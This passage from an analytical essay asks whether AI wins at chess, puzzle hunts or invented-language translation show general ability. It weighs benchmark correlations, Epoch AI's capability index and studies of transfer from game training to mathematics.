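The choice of tests explains part of the spread. Two of the five benchmarks behind the 90% are mathematics tests, so their scores were bound to correlate. For comparison, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites 40% to 60% for the common factor in human intelligence tests. The higher figure for models doesn't show that their intelligence is more unified than people's, because the human figure comes from a single species, while the models range from small, old networks to the newest flagship models.

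Time alone can produce such correlations. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. Suppose that developers improve chess and coding through separate work, and that steady improvement over time accounts for 73% of the variance in each score. If the remaining differences are unrelated, the correlation between chess and coding will be 0.73, the same as Epoch's median, even without any shared ability.

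Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmark scores would look much the same in the deep and the contingent world. It finds slight evidence for the contingent world in a weaker second dimension of the data, on which Claude models stand out. These models did well on tasks that involve operating software and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was known to be working on. If a single ability determined all the scores, a company's priorities shouldn't affect them this much.

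*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) fits four abilities instead of one and places human groups on the same scales. This predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does. The best models are above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, the ability that FrontierMath falls under. On abstract visual puzzles, they have probably passed the average person, but they still trail human experts, a difference between abilities that a single number can't represent. However, only 6% of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks have scores, and four of the ten runs of the analysis put the human groups at different positions on the scales.

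### Where chess fits among the benchmarks

The direct evidence on chess is weak. Kolasani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.686 between chess ratings and scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. Their p-value of 0.089 implies that they compared only seven models. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.95, so the data are consistent with both no relation and a very close one.

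*A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by whether the same models do well on them. All three clustering methods put chess puzzles with tests of software engineering, command-line work and other economically useful tasks. FrontierMath was in another group. The suggested reason is that chess and these tasks reward thinking several steps ahead. The chess grouping is the best available argument that Epoch AI underrates the significance of chess. But many pairs of benchmarks had only a few models in common, and the same analysis put a geography-guessing game with competition mathematics, so some groupings are probably noise.

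Balrog, which tests models on a broader set of computer games, has a weight of 0.27 in Epoch AI's common dimension, close to the 0.30 of the highest-weighted science test. This also suggests that game scores can track general capability about as well as science scores do.

Chess results track general capability less closely when individual models are compared. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 scores 158.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 155.1, with overlapping margins of error. LLM Chess also has them nearly level, while the Lichess-scale leaderboard puts Gemini far ahead. Whether chess follows general capability for this pair therefore depends on the leaderboard, and a harness that penalises one model's formatting errors could hide a real relation or create a false one. The relation does not hold for specialised systems. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being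 very capable in its own field, and Queen is presumably an example.

Correlation between tasks also limits how much several milestones can prove together. If two milestones each have a likelihood ratio of 2 and are independent within each world, the ratios multiply to 4 and the forecaster's 30% rises to 63%. If any model that reaches one is certain to reach the other, the second adds nothing and the belief stays at 46%, where the first milestone left it. Someone who counts a chess win, a crossword title and a linguistics medal as three separate proofs is probably counting some of the same evidence more than once.

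### Whether training on games improves other reasoning

Correlations can't show whether skill at games or puzzles is inherently linked to general ability or just happens to accompany it. Researchers can find out by training a model on games or puzzles alone and then testing it on something else.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports such an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. After its general training, the model received no more mathematics and was trained only on puzzles that require a grid to satisfy a list of conditions. On a set of very hard olympiad problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%.

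That is a large effect, but the measure counts rare successes. A problem that the model solves on 5% of its attempts has an 81% chance of counting as solved after 32 attempts (1 − 0.95^32). The model had also learned mathematics before the experiment, so the puzzles may have taught it to search more persistently with knowledge it already had.

In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training on seven logic games raised average accuracy across several mathematics tests, with one answer per problem, from 44.5% to 48.2%. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3% to 20%, or two more problems out of 30. Training only on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives in which house, lowered the average slightly, to 44.0%.

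The training method matters as much as the game. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple video games improved performance on visual mathematics by 12.3%, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, reduced it by 1.9%. Practice at Snake helped most with coordinates and expressions, and practice at rotating objects helped with angles and lengths. The skills transferred mainly to problems that resemble the game. If the gains were fully general, the choice of game would matter less.

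*Stratagem* (2026) offers an explanation for uneven transfer. A model trained by self-play usually gets a reward only for the final result, so a trick that works only in one game gets the same reward as careful reasoning that would work anywhere. *Stratagem* adds a reward for abstract reasoning and reports substantial gains, especially in competition mathematics. A laboratory that only wanted to beat a grandmaster would have no reason to add such a reward, so its model might learn mostly tricks specific to that game.

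Transfer in the other direction is uneven too. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics. Only some were also better at other tasks, and those trained with reinforcement learning did much better than those trained by imitation. This is consistent with a model being excellent at mathematics but ordinary at chess. In October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* still called the extent of transfer "actively debated", though it argues that the conflicting findings can be reconciled.

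Most of these experiments used small models and simple games, and none trained a leading model to master strength at chess. They also need a comparison with other kinds of training, because any extra training might help. *GlyphBench* (2026) therefore compares a model trained on games with models trained on mathematics and on code, using the same reasoning problems.

If a laboratory trains a model to beat a chess grandmaster, the win will be only weak evidence of general ability. Comparing the model's scores on unrelated tasks before and after the chess training would be more useful. If those scores rose clearly, the training would have improved general ability, and the discount in the table would be too large.

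### Which kind of milestone reveals most

Chess, word puzzles and unfamiliar languages differ in how easily a model can succeed without general ability, and in how well anyone could tell.

| | Chess | Cryptic crosswords and puzzle hunts | Constructed and rarely written languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to memorising | High after the opening, because most games soon reach new positions | High for puzzles newer than the training data, lower for hunts in public archives | High only for a language invented after training, low for Esperanto |
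| Cost of special training | Low up to amateur level, unknown for grandmaster strength in a general model | Probably moderate for cryptics, which have many explained clues, and high for hunts, where the method changes with each puzzle | Very low for an existing language, since a few hours on one processor taught a small model Klingon |
| Clarity of the expert standard | Very high, through ratings and titles | High, through championship times and finishing a hunt | High at the Linguistics Olympiad, low where nobody speaks the language fluently |
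| Link to useful work | Weak, apart from planning ahead | Moderate for hunts, which require finding out what the task is | Strong for people whose languages have little written text |

Chess has the clearest standard, which is why it attracts the most bets, but special training for chess can make a win weaker evidence of general ability. A puzzle hunt is harder to train for because each one contains new kinds of puzzles. Finishing the Mystery Hunt would therefore be better evidence of general ability than beating a grandmaster. However, the prediction market on the Hunt allows models to search the internet and run programs, so a success would be evidence of what a model can do with those tools.

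A language that somebody invents after the model's release would be the hardest to prepare for. A developer could still train models on the general skill of learning from a grammar, but not on the language itself. If a forecaster thought an expert-level translation had a probability of 0.6 in the deep world and 0.1 in the contingent one, a success would raise the same 30% belief to 72%. These likelihoods are also invented, and the calculation assumes that the translation is judged reliably. If the language's inventor were the only judge, lenient judging could produce a "success" in either world and bring the two likelihoods much closer together.
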